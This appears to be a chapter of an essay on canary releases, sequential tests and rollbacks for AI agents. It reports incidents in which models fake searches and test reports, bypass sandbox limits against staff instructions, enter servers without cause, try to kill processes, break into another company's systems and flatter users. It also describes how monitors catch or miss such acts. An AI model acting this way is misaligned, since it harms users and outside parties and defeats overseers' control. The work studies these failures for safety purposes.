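A developer can also decide not to release a model at all. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

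### A canary for calculator hacking

The pretended searches described earlier show how a canary could have corrected a bad forecast. They occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4, while replay had predicted 1.7. Suppose OpenAI had first given GPT-5.4 to a small share of users and graded 70,000 turns. The expected number of cases is

$$70{,}000 \times \frac{11.0}{100{,}000} \approx 8 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 70{,}000 \times \frac{35.2}{100{,}000} \approx 25$$

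at the old and new rates. A rule to pause at 15 cases would separate them well. At the old rate, chance alone would trigger it about 1.3% of the time, and at the new rate it would fail to trigger about 1.5% of the time.

Far fewer cases would be enough to show that the forecast was wrong. At the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000, the canary should produce about one case, and the chance of five or more is below 1%. If OpenAI had seen seven, it would have known that its replay was wrong but would have had no evidence that the new model was worse than the old one. It would have had to repair the replay, but not necessarily withdraw the model. The company should therefore set separate thresholds for distrusting the forecast and for rolling back the model.

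For ChatGPT, 70,000 turns is a small trial, a tenth of the sample that Williams and colleagues used to check their forecasts. The company's agent handles 10,000 sessions a month. If each session has ten user messages, a canary with a tenth of the traffic would take seven months to reach 70,000 turns. A small company can use a canary to measure common faults like false test reports, but it has to rely on replay and on stopping after a single serious case for rare ones.

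### Looking at the data more than once

A company running a canary will look at the results before the canary ends. If it tests for a difference at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing one measurement window in advance, from day 7 to day 21 after GPT-5.4's release. A fixed window works well for scoring a forecast, but a team that may have to withdraw a model can't wait three weeks.

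The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every turn. It compares an acceptable rate r₀ with an unacceptable rate r₁. After n turns with k cases, the score is

$$\Lambda = k \ln\frac{r_1}{r_0} - n\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Each case raises the score and each turn lowers it slightly. For error rates of about 1.5% in both directions, the company rolls back when the score reaches 4.18 and clears the new version when it falls to −4.18. With the two rates of calculator hacking, the limits are:

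| Turns so far | Roll back at | Clear the new version at |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 or more cases | Too early |
| 20,000 | 8 or more | 0 |
| 30,000 | 10 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 40,000 | 12 or more | 4 or fewer |

On average, this test would reach a decision after somewhat under 30,000 turns at the new rate and about 36,000 at the old one, instead of 70,000. The test assumes the turns are independent, so if one user's unusual habit produces most of the cases, the company should count affected users instead of turns.

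### Who gets the new version

Volunteers are easy to recruit, but their results can mislead because they may use the agent differently from their colleagues. Suppose they do more difficult work, and the old version gave them false reports in 2% of sessions, compared with 1% for everyone else. If the new version is no better or worse, the volunteers will still get false reports at twice the rate of their colleagues, and the company would probably blame the upgrade.

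It can avoid this by giving half of the volunteers the old version. The comparison is then fair, although the result applies only to volunteers. Running both versions at the same time also protects against the week-to-week changes described earlier.

If the company assigned a version at random for each session, the two versions would also share a repository and its notes, so a bad note from one could cause a false report by the other. The company should instead assign whole repositories to each version if it has enough of them. If it has only one, it can at least give each version its own copy of the notes.

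### Harm that appears later

The grader can catch a false test report the same day, but people notice some harmful faults only when they run into them. Suppose people discover these faults at a steady pace, half of them within three weeks of their appearing. By the end of a two-week canary, they would have found only about a fifth of the faults it produced. The company should therefore keep checking the canary's work after the canary ends, and attribute each fault to the version that caused it.

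Two weeks is also too short to show how the new version behaves once it has accumulated six weeks of its own notes. Until histories that long exist, the company should expand access slowly.

Switching back to the old model doesn't undo what the new one did. The code it wrote stays in the repository, and experiments by Das and colleagues suggest that its notes can influence whichever model reads them next. A rollback plan needs snapshots of the repository and the notes from before the canary, and a way to keep the good work that people have done since.

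### What Anthropic found in internal use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes what a short check before internal use can miss. Anthropic kept an early version away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen assessments, including a replay of a week of real prompts from those agents. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

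Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with versions before the final one. The most worrying behaviours had not appeared during the 24 hours. Anthropic says its automated auditor does not imitate very long sessions well, and that the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in the number of transcripts it had. The test group was also too small to cover the variety of later use, and the short window encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

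According to the card's estimates from automated monitoring of internal use, attempts to get round restrictions occurred in less than 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest acts in less than 0.0002%, or 2 per million. At these rates, even a week of replayed prompts could easily contain no cases. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models, with more tests inside the software its agents use.

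Internal use can also help to check a model's behaviour when the model recognises tests. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned more often than other recent models that it was being tested, and Anthropic pointed to good results from internal pilot use and realistic sandboxes. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that this mitigates the problem. I think observing a model in real work is about the best available check on whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test, but a pilot can only check behaviours common enough to appear in it.

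### OpenAI's long-horizon model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) gives the clearest public example of the whole cycle, from a missed failure to restored access. It describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of staff under monitoring and saw failures that its existing tests had not caught.

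In one case, staff had told the model to post a benchmark's results only to Slack. The benchmark's own instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead, bypassing the sandbox's restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a security check blocked it. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself.

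The company paused internal access and made several changes. It built new tests from the incidents, and reports that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. A new monitor checks the whole trajectory and can pause a session. Users can also see more of what the agent has done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In one of these, the model entered, without good reason, other servers belonging to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to enter colleagues' servers. In another, it tried to shut down every process it could on a machine, but the command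 timed out.

A footnote adds that the replays are "not guaranteed to pursue the same misaligned action every time", because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Some reruns would therefore probably have gone better even without the new safeguards. To measure the new safeguards' effect, OpenAI would need to do reruns with the old safeguards as a control, and count how often the model attempted a misaligned action separately from how often the safeguards caught it.

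A monitor can also be tested on recorded activity, which avoids the randomness. OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring on activity recorded during the Hugging Face attack, in which its agents had broken into another company's systems. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. Because the actions were fixed, this shows directly that the monitor would have caught them. But the company already knew about the attack when it improved the monitor, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next, unfamiliar attack.

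OpenAI restored limited access after it had replayed the internal environments. In July, several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access. It did not publish any rates or the number of environments, attempts or sessions. Zero serious cases in 300 independent sessions would only put an upper bound of 1% on the rate, while zero in 30,000 would lower that bound to 0.01%.

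### Criticism of the pause and the return

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for its candour, but argued in his newsletter thezvi that it had restored access without fixing the cause. He thinks the model still prioritises finishing a task over following its instructions, and that the company mostly got better at catching this behaviour. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, but worries that repeatedly patching individual failures leaves the underlying problem in place as models become more capable.

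He also quotes two people at OpenAI who took a more favourable view. One, who posts as roon, thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this hurt its own research. The other, Dean Ball, argued for careful measurement and monitoring instead of alarmism or complacency. In the remarks quoted, neither of them answers the objection about the cause.

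I think Mowshowitz is right about what the published replay can support, because the results include how many bad actions the safeguards caught but not whether the model attempted fewer. OpenAI did also change the model's training, and it could largely settle whether attempts fell by publishing the number per session before and after that change.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the separate objection that internal use can harm people outside the company. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. Internal use is therefore a small release only if the agent's access is also limited.

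### The GPT-4o rollback

A live trial can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this passed review. The offline tests generally looked good, and a small live trial suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response.

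The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The trial had a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures. A model trained to win approval will probably score well on a measure of approval. The company could make the same mistake if it judged its canary by how satisfied engineers are, because engineers who read that the tests passed will be pleased even if the report is false.

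OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the trial's numbers look good, and to consider an opt-in testing phase. For the company, this means that if an experienced tester has doubts, it delays the next stage until someone has turned those doubts into a test and run it.

### Exposing users to a suspected fault

A canary tests the new version on people who may not know about it. The usual defence is that releasing to everyone would expose more people. At the rates of calculator hacking, the canary of 70,000 turns would contain about 17 more pretended searches than the old model would have produced, and 100 million turns after a full release would contain about 24,000 more.

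That argument works when the company doesn't know which version is better. It is much weaker when replay has already shown a serious fault, such as an agent deleting customer data. A canary to learn how often that happens would be hard to justify, because the company can measure the fault further in the sandbox without involving anyone.

For milder faults, the company should tell people that they have a trial version and let them switch back. Telling them may change their behaviour, and letting them switch makes the sample less representative, but both drawbacks are acceptable. People outside the company can't consent to the trial, so the trial version should need approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic similarly urged the partners who received Mythos Preview not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

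A deliberately misaligned model organism should never leave the sandbox. Its fault is already known, so releasing it would put users at risk with no prospect of a better agent. Its rate of misbehaviour among real users would also be weak evidence about the production model.

Withdrawing the organism wouldn't remove its influence either. Its notes could mislead the next agent that reads them, and a later model trained on a log of its work could pick up the trait.

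The company may still want to know whether its live monitoring would catch the organism's trait. It can add recordings of the organism's sandbox runs, without labeling them, to the queue that the graders and reviewers read. That tests the monitoring on known cases while the organism stays cut off from users, live tools and the network.
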